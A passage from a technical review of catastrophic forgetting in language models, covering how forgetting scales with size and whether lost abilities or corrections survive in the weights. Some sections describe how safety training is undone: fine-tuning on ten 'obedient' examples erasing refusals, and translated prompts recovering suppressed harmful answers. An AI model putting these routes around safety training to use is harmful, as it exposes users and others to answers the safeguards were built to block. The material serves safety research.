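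Bach and colleagues think that examples with large gradients pull a model back towards its pretrained state, before safety training. Models trained on these examples did end up slightly closer to the pretrained version than the others did. On Qwen, their KL divergence from it was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for models trained on examples with median gradients. But they had also moved further from the safety-trained version, so some of the extra damage may come from larger changes to the model. Compared with the median examples, those with the smallest gradients preserved refusals even better but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

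A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests may still represent them as dangerous. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify harmful requests from the activations of such models. This finding is relevant to whether fine-tuning erases refusal behaviour or only suppresses it.

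## How forgetting depends on model size

Most of the language models tested so far have between 1 and 14 billion weights, but developers deploy models many times larger. Whether the results apply to those larger models depends on how forgetting changes with size. Some researchers found that larger models forget less, some found that they forget more, and some found no consistent difference.

### Evidence that larger models forget less

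Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on one image-classification task after another, and the larger pretrained networks forgot less. The benefit of size depended on pretraining. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises their suggested explanation, that hidden activations for different inputs are more nearly orthogonal in larger models and so overlap less. French tried to reduce this overlap in 1991, but on this explanation it shrinks as models grow, without any special method.

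The same review describes a finding that wide networks forget less than deeper ones with the same number of weights, so forgetting depends on more than the number of weights. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) found that larger pretrained language models forgot less on sequences of 5 and 15 varied tasks, as did models pretrained on more diverse text. Harmon and colleagues found that larger released models forgot less after training on a specialised subject and after instruction tuning, though released models of different sizes can differ in other ways.

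### Evidence that larger models forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how sentences relate and writing headlines. After each task, they tested general knowledge with MMLU, reading comprehension with RACE, a set of school exam questions, and reasoning with six other tests.

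The study measured forgetting as the percentage fall from the starting score, averaged over the five rounds. Forgetting of general knowledge rose steadily with model size, from 9.5% to 18.4%. Harmon and colleagues, among others, cite the study as evidence that larger models forget more.

The raw scores suggest a different reading. MMLU and RACE both offer four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. The last column below is calculated from the scores, and gives the share of each model's lead over guessing on RACE that had gone by the end:

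| Weights | MMLU, start → end | Reported forgetting | RACE, start → end | Reported forgetting | Lead over guessing lost, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5% | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7% | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6% | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8% | 66% |

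Every model scored near chance on MMLU by the end. The smallest had started only two points above chance, so its score had little room to fall. Luo and colleagues give the same explanation, noting that the larger models started higher.

RACE is a better test because none of the models fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 3-billion and 7.1-billion models also started within half a point of each other, and the larger one forgot slightly less. The largest model lost the smallest share of its initial score above guessing, and the smallest model lost the largest share. The study therefore does not establish that larger models forget more, but it does show that five rounds of narrow training can erase most of what any of these models could do on such tests.

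The TRACE experiments have the same problem. All five models ended with almost equally low scores on school maths, and the model whose score fell the most, Llama-2-13B-Chat, had started with the highest.

Training history made a larger difference than size in some of these comparisons. LLaMA-7B lost 34.6% of its MMLU score by the study's measure, while Alpaca-7B, the same model after general instruction tuning, lost 18.1%. However, BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, forgot more than BLOOM did, though it also started with a higher score. The researchers used only one order of tasks, which limits what can be concluded from any single gap.

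### Evidence for no clear trend

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of sizes. It fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data, and compared each with its starting version on 28 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover knowledge as well as habits such as refusing, citing sources and keeping to a format.

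Forgetting did not depend consistently on model size overall, but it did for some abilities. Smaller models lost more of their accuracy in citing sources. Small and medium-sized models lost more of their maths ability than large ones, and their answers left out more of the needed information. Some of these models also began refusing harmless questions that lacked a detail, which the large models mostly did not do. Losses in code, languages other than English and formatting had no regular relation to size.

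Only two of the seven models were large, a Llama with 70 billion weights and a Qwen with 80 billion. The Qwen is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each word, so its total size may overstate how large it effectively is. Qwen models were also generally more stable than the others. With so few large models, a difference between families can easily hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

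In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared models from a single family, Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. They found the same trade-off between learning the new task and losing older abilities at each size. Larger models started with better general scores, but they still lost some of their older abilities as they learned the new task.

### A law that includes model size

Two groups have fitted formulas to forgetting, and people sometimes cite both as laws about model size. Only one of them varied it.

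Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They gave each one about 100 tokens of text per weight, then fine-tuned all the weights on text from one of twelve subjects. Their measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on the original kind of text:

rise in pretraining loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

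N is the number of weights, and D is the number of unique tokens in the new data. D is in the numerator because a model can train longer on a large data set before it begins to overfit, and so drifts further. The variable p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the new data as replay, and B sets how much the replay helps. The exponents α and β control how strongly model size and data size matter, and A sets the overall scale.

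E is between 0.05 and 0.06 for every subject, and increasing model size does not remove it. Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, which improves the model a little. Fine-tuning at a higher, constant rate undoes some of that improvement, even on the same kind of text used in pretraining.

For scientific papers, the fitted values are A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. A tenfold larger model therefore has its first term multiplied by 10^−0.74, or 0.18. Here is what the law gives for 3 million tokens of new text:

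| Rise in pretraining loss | 100 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22 | 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 |
| 1% replay | 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.07 |

Making the model ten times larger removes 82% of the forgetting that depends on size, but only about 60% of total forgetting. In other subjects, the same increase removes between 52% and 85% of the size-dependent part. Replaying 1% of pretraining text helps the small model almost as much as making it ten times larger, since p = 0.01 multiplies N by 6.44 in the formula.

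The law fits well, with an average error of about half a percent of the whole loss. But if the loss is around 3, that error is about 0.015, half the 0.03 in the table. Bethune and colleagues also checked that a law fitted to their three smallest models predicted the results for the two largest. It may not hold for a model a hundred times bigger.

Reversing even a small rise in loss can take a lot of computing time for a large model. In the same experiments, the smallest models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress. Larger models lost a smaller share, but recovering it would take more computing time because each gain had required more computation.

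### A law about the number of weights that change

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, used one model throughout, Llama-2-7B-Chat. What varied was the size of the LoRA addition. The measure of forgetting is how badly the fine-tuned model predicts the original model's choice of the next word on Wikipedia text. It is above zero even before training, because the original model is not certain of its own choices. The fitted law is

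forgetting = s − c × ((a/P)^α + (b/T)^β)^ρ

P is the number of weights that training can change and T is the number of steps. As either grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises towards a limit, which is s when both are very large. The constant c sets how far below s forgetting begins, a and b set the scales on which P and T act, and the three exponents control how quickly forgetting approaches the limit.

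With the values fitted to OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, s is about 0.99. After 200 steps, raising P from 20 million to 200 million raises forgetting from about 0.86 to 0.89. So training ten times as many weights makes a small difference, and in the opposite direction from the effect of N in the other law. There is no contradiction, because P counts the weights that training may change and N counts all the weights in the model. (One appendix gives the smallest LoRA addition in the study as 640 million weights. The paper's other figures imply 20 million.)

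Kalajdzievski found that most of the effect came from how well the model had learned the new data. On OpenOrca, forgetting was close to a straight line:

forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × (loss on the new data)

This line explained 95% of the variation, and a similar line explained 97% for a set of recent news articles. The paper infers that larger models forget more mainly because they learn new data better. This plausibly explains some results, but the experiment can't test it because it used only one size of model. The line also did not hold for other ways of fine-tuning. When only the top three layers were trained, it explained 19% of the variation, compared with 87% for the law that uses P and T.

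### Spare capacity

The most direct explanation for why larger models might forget less is that they can store more. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, start from estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with 6 million weights would then hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 tokens per weight. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. A model with the same design but only 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish with almost no loss of English, provided that fine-tuning also penalised changes in its predictions on the kind of text it was pretrained on.

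To study the effect of size, the researchers pretrained models of several sizes until all had the same loss, then trained each on Spanish until it reached a fixed target. The larger models forgot less. With a strong penalty, the small models often failed to reach the target even after 100 passes through the data, as one would expect if they had no spare capacity. With a weak penalty, they reached it but forgot heavily.

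However, a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so the larger models in this comparison also had less pretraining for their size. The result is evidence about spare capacity, which depends on both model size and the amount of pretraining. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer made a model larger and also trained it on proportionally more text.

Replay affected forgetting much more than model size did. Marek and colleagues trained a grid of models on educational web pages and then on maths. They expressed forgetting as wasted pretraining, so a score of 90% means that the model ended no better on the old text than one pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. At a given starting loss, larger models wasted less, but penalising changes on replayed text removed most of the waste at every size. The law from Bethune and colleagues also suggests that replay matters more than size.

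Most of these models had at most 46 million weights. In their one test at the billion scale, Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They had no access to its pretraining data, so they had the model generate text from only the start-of-document marker. Penalising changes on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of general knowledge. The samples they print are the openings of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Such text reflects what the model learned in pretraining and may contain very little of what later rounds corrected, such as refusals.

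### Why small models overwrite rare things

Capacity doesn't fully explain forgetting, since a network can forget one task while learning another even when it has room for both. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied how capacity and forgetting are connected by pretraining models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and inserting an invented task at controlled intervals. The task was to compare pairs of arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order.

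The small models learned a little each time the task appeared and forgot it before the next time. Larger models retained more and built on it. In a further test, the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but grouped them, giving 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each. Wider gaps between the groups led to a higher loss on the task.

They explain this with a simpler, linear model of learning. In it, the gradient from the common tasks obeys

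length of gradient ≤ 2 × √(λ × δ)

where δ is how much of the common tasks the model has still to learn, and λ is a constant that depends on the data. A model with few hidden units can never bring δ close to zero, so the common tasks go on pushing its weights around and overwrite anything rare. A larger model learns the common tasks almost completely. If δ falls from 0.16 to 0.01, the limit on the gradient falls to a quarter, and rare features can survive.

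The real language models showed some sign of this. In a model with 20 million weights, the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient for the invented task averaged 0.10 but varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with 1 billion weights, it stayed near zero. Under the first-order formula, a positive cosine should help the task, so the variation is better evidence of interference than the average is.

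This mechanism may protect a correction less well than it protects a rare fact during pretraining. It depends on the model having already learned the other data, so that the data produces small gradients. A round of repair consists of examples that the model currently gets wrong, and these produce large gradients regardless of model size.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found a related weakness in how small networks learn later data. They trained simple image networks on randomly labelled pictures and then mostly on a real task. Small networks had enough capacity to learn the real task, but they ended up less accurate on it than if they had seen it first. Wide networks were about equally accurate in either order, and they reused fewer of the hidden units that had been most active on the randomly labelled pictures. But when they pretrained language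 models with 100 million to 1 billion weights and increased the amount of text along with the size, early training on code, maths or another language harmed later learning of English at every size. Adding weights seems to help when it gives the model more capacity relative to its data.

### Models pretrained for very long

Developers often train small models on far more text than their size would seem to justify, because small models are cheap to run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects later training by fine-tuning versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more text. After instruction tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion,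 and about the same as the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

OLMo-7B showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be immune, or this one may not have been trained on enough tokens for the decline to appear. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight, while OLMo-7B was trained on only about 430 per weight. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, a model the size of OLMo-7B would start to decline at around 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15 trillion used to train Llama-3-8B.

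The saved versions of OLMo-1B came from a single run, so their learning rates differed too. Springer and colleagues avoided that problem by pretraining their own models with 15 to 90 million weights. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented the decline on some tasks but not on others.

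They also analysed a linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. In an idealised version, learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise something new to damage, at a cost of hσ, where h depends on the amount of noise. Suppose that h is 0.8:

| Strength of pattern | Reduction in loss | Added damage from noise | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
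| 3 | 9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.15 |

Once the remaining patterns are weaker than h, more pretraining makes the disturbed model worse. Gentler fine-tuning is like a smaller h, so that point comes later in pretraining.

Two models with equal pretraining losses can differ in how easily they forget. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a pretraining method designed to keep the loss low near the weights, as well as at them, reduced later forgetting without improving the pretraining loss. The advantage over ordinary pretraining did not shrink as the models grew, and in some cases it increased.

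### What each comparison holds fixed

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of a fair comparison between a large model and a small one:

| Study | Weights | Held fixed | Measure of forgetting | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 1.1 to 7.1 billion | Data, passes, learning rate | Percentage fall in score | More forgetting |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | Pretraining tokens per weight | Rise in pretraining loss | Less forgetting |
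| Marek and colleagues | Mostly up to 46 million | Pretraining loss, new-task loss | Rise in pretraining loss | Less forgetting |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | New-task score | Fall in older scores | Same trade-off |
| Thede and colleagues | 4 to 80 billion | Data, one pass per method | Percentage change in score | No consistent effect |
| Springer and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion | Total pretraining tokens | Score after fine-tuning | Decline only in the smaller |

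Starting scores matter most when training lowers every model to the same minimum score, as in the BLOOMZ experiments. Even when it doesn't, which model forgets more can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage of the starting score. If a large model falls from 80 to 70 and a small one from 40 to 34, the large model loses more points (10 versus 6) but a smaller percentage of its score (12.5% versus 15%).

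After the same number of steps with the same data and learning rate, a larger model may have learned the new task better, in which case some of its extra forgetting would come from the extra learning. Comparing models at the same new-task score avoids this problem, but models can need different amounts of change to reach that score. A large model that already does fairly well on the new task has less to learn, which Luo and colleagues suggest might help models with 70 billion weights or more forget less.

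The amount of pretraining also affects comparisons between model sizes. Training every model on the same number of tokens per weight fills about the same share of each model's capacity, while training them all on the same total number of tokens fills much more of the small models' capacity. Developers often use similar amounts of text for every model in a family, and Marek and colleagues cite ratios of up to 60,000 tokens per weight for small released models. Comparing sizes within such a family therefore partly measures the effect of overtraining.

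Among models with fewer than about a billion weights, there is good evidence that larger ones lose less general knowledge, from several groups that controlled the models' pretraining. Above that size, most comparisons use released models, and the trend is weak or absent. One possible explanation is that size helps mainly by providing spare capacity, so adding more does little for a model that already has enough. No experiment has tested this explanation directly in models with tens of billions of weights.

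### Corrections in models of different sizes

None of these studies fine-tunes models of several sizes on the same sequence of behavioural corrections and retests each correction after every round. Some narrower results are relevant to whether corrections last longer in larger models, but they conflict.

When Jin and Ren corrected single wrong answers in two FLAN-T5 models, the corrections lasted better in the larger one, by about 11 percentage points without replay. But the percentages suggest that the two models received only about 46 and 60 corrections, so the gap could be due to chance. The corrections also differed between the models, because each was trained on its own mistakes.

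In Gupta and colleagues' MEMIT experiments on editing facts, by contrast, the larger model collapsed sooner. GPT-J has four times as many weights as GPT2-XL but collapsed after about a third as many edits. This is only one pair of models, and their designs differ, so size may not explain the result.

Thede and colleagues measured refusals across the widest range of model sizes. After DPO on legal data, refusals of unsafe requests fell by an average of 1.1% in the Qwen models and 7.1% in the Llama models, with no clear dependence on size. They ran only one or two stages of training, so the result is weak evidence about a long series of repairs. Kalajdzievski measured refusals at only one size, in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused 32 of 50 harmful instructions before fine-tuning, 24 after training on news articles and 16 after training on OpenOrca.

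Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that larger models may be worse at keeping such behaviour. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity, and they report that it increases with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data into limited space. When a small amount of new data arrives, the change in how well the model compresses each older data set is inversely proportional to that set's size:

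size of data set × change in compression = the same value for every set

According to the theorem, if the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. But the theorem assumes an ideal compressor that fits all the data together. A real model trains on one dataset after another and does not record how much text produced each behaviour, so the theorem does not predict this ratio for any actual correction.

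The experimental result does not depend on the theory. As Bach and colleagues summarise it, larger models lost the trained behaviour faster at first and then more slowly. But the second round of training used examples of the opposite behaviour, and larger models often learn faster, so they could have lost the first behaviour quickly just by learning the new examples quickly. The experiment does not show whether a larger model would lose more of an earlier correction when a developer later fixes an unrelated fault, because that training would not use examples that oppose the correction.

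## Tests of whether forgotten behaviour is erased or only unexpressed

When a correction stops working, its test score falls, but the score doesn't show whether the weights still store what the correction taught. Judged by its outputs, a model that has forgotten a task can closely resemble one that never learned it. In *Forget About It* (2025), language models with 3 and 11 billion weights learned a series of tasks, starting with one called Simpl. After 2,000 steps, the loss on Simpl was of the same order of magnitude as that of a model trained on every task except Simpl.

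Researchers have tested whether forgotten behaviour survives by retraining the model and timing how fast the behaviour returns, by asking for it in a different way, and by repairing the weights without new training data. Many of these tests have found that more of the behaviour survived than the model's scores suggested, though some behaviour is erased, for example when a small model runs out of capacity.

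### Relearning speed

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied human memory in 1885 by measuring savings, which is how much less training it takes to relearn something than to learn it the first time:

savings = 1 − (training needed to relearn) / (training needed at first)

A network that first needed 40 passes and later needed 10 would have savings of 75%.

Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this idea to their rebuilt arithmetic network. After training on the twos, the network got 12.5% of the ones right. They then trained it on a mixture of the ones and new facts, the threes. It got 86.3% of the ones right after three passes and 97.5% after five.

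This quick recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because over the first five passes the network did about as well on the threes, which it had never seen. Much of the early speed must therefore have come from something that helps with any addition fact, such as familiarity with the output code. Only over a longer period, the first 25 passes, did the network make significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. The ones were not simply easier, since Hetherington and Seidenberg found no significant difference when they trained networks from random weights on both sets. The later gap is therefore stronger evidence that something remained from the earlier training.

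The two-weight model shows how a trace of a correction can survive when the output seems to have returned to its starting value. After training on correction A and then B, the model's output on A is 0.04, close to the 0 it gave before any training. But if the model is trained only on B, its output on A is −0.6. The difference of 0.64 is the remaining effect of correction A.

The same control works for larger networks. One network learns the old material and then the new, another learns only the new, and both then train on the old. Both gain whatever general skill the new material provides, so any difference in how fast they learn the old material must come from the first network's earlier training. But that network may have kept only a general skill from the old material. To find out whether it kept particular facts, researchers have to test it on old facts that the retraining leaves out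 and that nobody could guess from the rest.

### Facts left out of the retraining

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, fine-tuned it to answer questions about those same people, and then fine-tuned it again to answer questions about 20,000 new ones.

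Accuracy on the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the second round. The researchers then trained saved versions of the model for one pass on questions about half of the original group and tested them on the other half. One person's birthday reveals nothing about another's, so this training could not have taught the missing facts. Yet after it, the version saved at the end of the drop answered nearly 100% of the questions about the untrained half correctly, and the version saved at the end of the round answered 96% correctly.

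Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model kept its knowledge but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question. The first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the original question training had, and undid its effect.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a similar recovery in mathematics. Models that seemed to have lost mathematical ability regained it after training only on the format of answers, so they are unlikely to have relearned the maths.

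Zheng and colleagues traced much of the early collapse to the lowest layers of the network, which process the input first. They found that freezing these layers during the second round reduced the damage without using any old data, although replay worked better:

| Second round of training | Original group right | New group right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Lowest seven layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
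| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

The right number of layers to freeze depends on the task. In ten rounds of factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing the lowest layer after the first round raised the share of successful edits from 62.5% to 70.9%. Freezing the lowest six layers in all ten rounds lowered it to 51.5%, probably because the model then had too little freedom to learn the new facts.

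### Asking in a different way

Retraining always changes the weights, so it can add something as well as reveal it. A different prompt avoids this problem. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argue that a model's answer depends on an implicit guess about which task the prompt poses, and that fine-tuning shifts this guess towards the new tasks. In symbols:

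P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it treats a prompt as the old task and never when it treats it as the new one. If fine-tuning lowers the probability that the model treats the prompt as the old task from 1 to 0.1, accuracy falls from 90% to 9%, although the underlying skill has not changed. A prompt that raises this probability to 0.6 would bring accuracy back up to 54%.

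Conjugate prompting tests whether a forgotten ability is only unexpressed by changing a prompt so that it looks less like the fine-tuning data but still requires the same ability. Translating prompts into other languages does this, since most fine-tuning data are in English. In experiments, translation recovered some of the abilities that models had lost to instruction tuning and to training on code. It also brought back harmful answers that safety training had suppressed.

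That last result may instead have occurred because the safety training never had much effect in the other languages. Either way, the developer has much the same problem, because the fault is still there when a user asks in a different way. Even if a new prompt fails to bring an ability back, the ability may still be there, since another prompt or a little retraining might restore it.

### Removing part of the weight change

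Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, propose a way that learning new facts could hide old ones. In their simplified model, the hidden activations for all facts share a common component, so training on new facts also moves the activations for old facts. If the new answers all come from one group, such as a set of cities that the old facts never use, the activations for every old fact move towards that group by about the same amount.

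For example, suppose a model scores Boston at 5, Chicago at 3 and Paris at 2 for an old question whose answer is Boston. If training on new facts adds 4 points to every city in a group that includes Paris but not Boston or Chicago, the model answers Paris, which now scores 6. The old knowledge is intact, because Boston still scores higher than Chicago, and subtracting the 4 points would restore the right answer.

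Palit and colleagues found this pattern in the language model OLMo 2 1B. They fine-tuned it on facts about invented people and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts collapsed, returned as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined, without any replay. Removing the largest component of the change in each weight matrix mostly eliminated the collapse, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

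Recall of the old facts didn't return by itself when the new facts concerned the manufacturers of real products. A product's type hints at the type of manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training never removed it. Removing the largest component still restored recall of most of the old facts, but in both experiments it also lowered recall of the new ones.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repair a model using only its weights from before and after fine-tuning. Their method splits the change in each matrix into components of different strengths, keeps the strong ones and discards the rest. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths were 12, 5, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the median would be 1 and only the first two components would survive. They assume that the strong components contain the new learning and the weak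 ones are mostly noise from training on small batches.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested all 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Scores fell by at least three points in 30 of the 126 comparisons. On average, their repair method recovered 80.9% of those losses and kept 97.3% of the accuracy on the new task. In the worst case, training on medical questions had cut Qwen's accuracy in school maths from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair recovered 87.6% of the loss.

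A simple weighted average of the old and new weights recovered almost as much, 76.3%. The main advantage of Abro and Tahir's method was that it kept more of fine-tuning's gains on other benchmarks, 73.1% compared with 55.8% for averaging.

One repair removes the strongest component and the other keeps it, which may be because they address different kinds of damage. Palit and colleagues were reversing a shift common to many facts, while Abro and Tahir were removing small changes spread across the weights.

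Both methods also use the weights from before fine-tuning, and simply restoring those weights would recover everything. Recovery alone therefore does not prove that the damaged model still contained the lost ability. Palit and colleagues' experiment is more informative because removing a small part of the change was enough to recover the old facts, so the rest of the fine-tuning had evidently left them usable.

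### Adding a small network

HyperRepair, the method from Tang and colleagues, leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small network that adjusts the model's final activations. A second network generates this addition from a summary of how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on 150 general prompts. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks. But the fine-tuned models had not lost everything, so the share of the loss that HyperRepair recovered is smaller. These figures are averages over three new tasks for each model:

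| Model | Original score | After fine-tuning | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 51% |

Across both models, HyperRepair recovered about 62% of the lost points. Some of this may be new skill, because the repair method learned from labelled examples of general tasks. On one benchmark, Qwen's score rose from 51.4% to 53.8% after fine-tuning, so there was no loss to recover, but the repair still raised it to 65.4%.

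The largest recoveries are hard to explain as new learning during the repair. After Qwen was fine-tuned to classify voice commands, its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 39.3% to zero. The repair brought it back to 35.8%. The network added in the repair has fewer than 10 million weights, far too few to solve such problems by itself, so most of the ability must have survived in the fine-tuned model.

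### Restoring a lost correction

A developer whose earlier correction has stopped working may not need to repeat all of the original training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples with instructions to be completely obedient. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that it did not answer, fell from 100% to 0%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten other harmful requests and trained the damaged model on these for ten passes, which raised the score to about 99%. Freezing the lowest six layers during the obedience training would have kept the share of harmful requests that succeeded to about 1%.

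This repair took only ten examples, but it doesn't show that the original safety training had survived. A chat model that never had safety training might also learn to refuse from them, perhaps by refusing everything. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to give the same ten examples to a model without earlier safety training and test both models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

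Abro and Tahir's repair used no refusals at all. In four of the six cases in which they tested safety, fine-tuning on an unrelated task had reduced refusals of harmful requests:

| Model and new task | Before | After fine-tuning | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, common sense | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 68% |
| Llama, factual questions | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
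| Llama, medicine | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 59% |
| Qwen, common sense | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% | 90% |

In the other two cases, fine-tuning had increased refusals and the repair lowered them again, in one case to 3.5 points below their original level. The method therefore tends to move behaviour back towards the earlier version, whether or not that is an improvement. Abro and Tahir applied it after single rounds of fine-tuning, so how well it would work after several corrections in a row is unknown.

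### Faults that survive a correction

If fine-tuning often hides old behaviour without erasing it, a correction may only hide the fault it was meant to remove. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that lost corrections survive, because most of these experiments tracked abilities or facts learned during long pretraining. Many faults also come from pretraining, whereas corrections come from later fine-tuning.

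In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around old abilities. They pretrained a small model to count how often a letter appears in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that often contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could find the answer by counting *a* and adding one, and it seemed to lose the ability to report the count of *a*. When the fine-tuning learning rate was low, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability. Higher learning rates could change the underlying computation more.

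Jain and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could remove a habit from models that write children's stories. They trained the models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose pretraining had included no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model:

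| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| Twists trained out, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained out, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Four other attempts to train twists out | 31–69% | 81–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |

The first three rows give the fairest comparison, because those models all started at 12%. The four other models were still writing many twists before retraining, so their high scores after 30 steps are weaker evidence of hidden memory. In the two models that had apparently stopped, the habit returned faster than the control model learned it. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/16, so each may come from only 16 stories, and individual differences could be due to chance. But the loss on stories with twists supports the same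 conclusion. In the models that had once learned twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

Whether a hidden fault survives depends on how much more training follows. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on strings generated by an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules, but could still interpret them when they appeared in a prompt. They lost this ability only after many times more training.

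The researchers attribute the fast change to a consistent push from the gradient and the slow one to random noise in the updates. With the Adam optimiser, each step has a size of roughly the learning rate η, so after t steps

movement from a consistent push ∝ η × t

movement from random noise ∝ η × √t

The noise term grows more slowly because random steps partly cancel. If the learning rate is ten times lower, the model needs ten times as many steps to suppress a behaviour, but a hundred times as many for noise to erase it. The timings in the experiment followed this pattern. By the time the model has learned the new behaviour at the lower rate, noise has moved the weights only about a third as far as it would have at the higher rate (0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32). Correcting a model at a lower learning rate should therefore do less damage to its other abilities, but also leave more of the original fault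 in place.

Luo, Lee and colleagues saw a similar separation in a model that had learned English and French and then trained only on English. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. If French returned to the training data before about step 100, the model recovered it immediately, but after that it relearned French much less easily. The period in which a behaviour is hidden but intact can therefore be fairly short. In two larger models trained on code, they found the separation only in limited cases.

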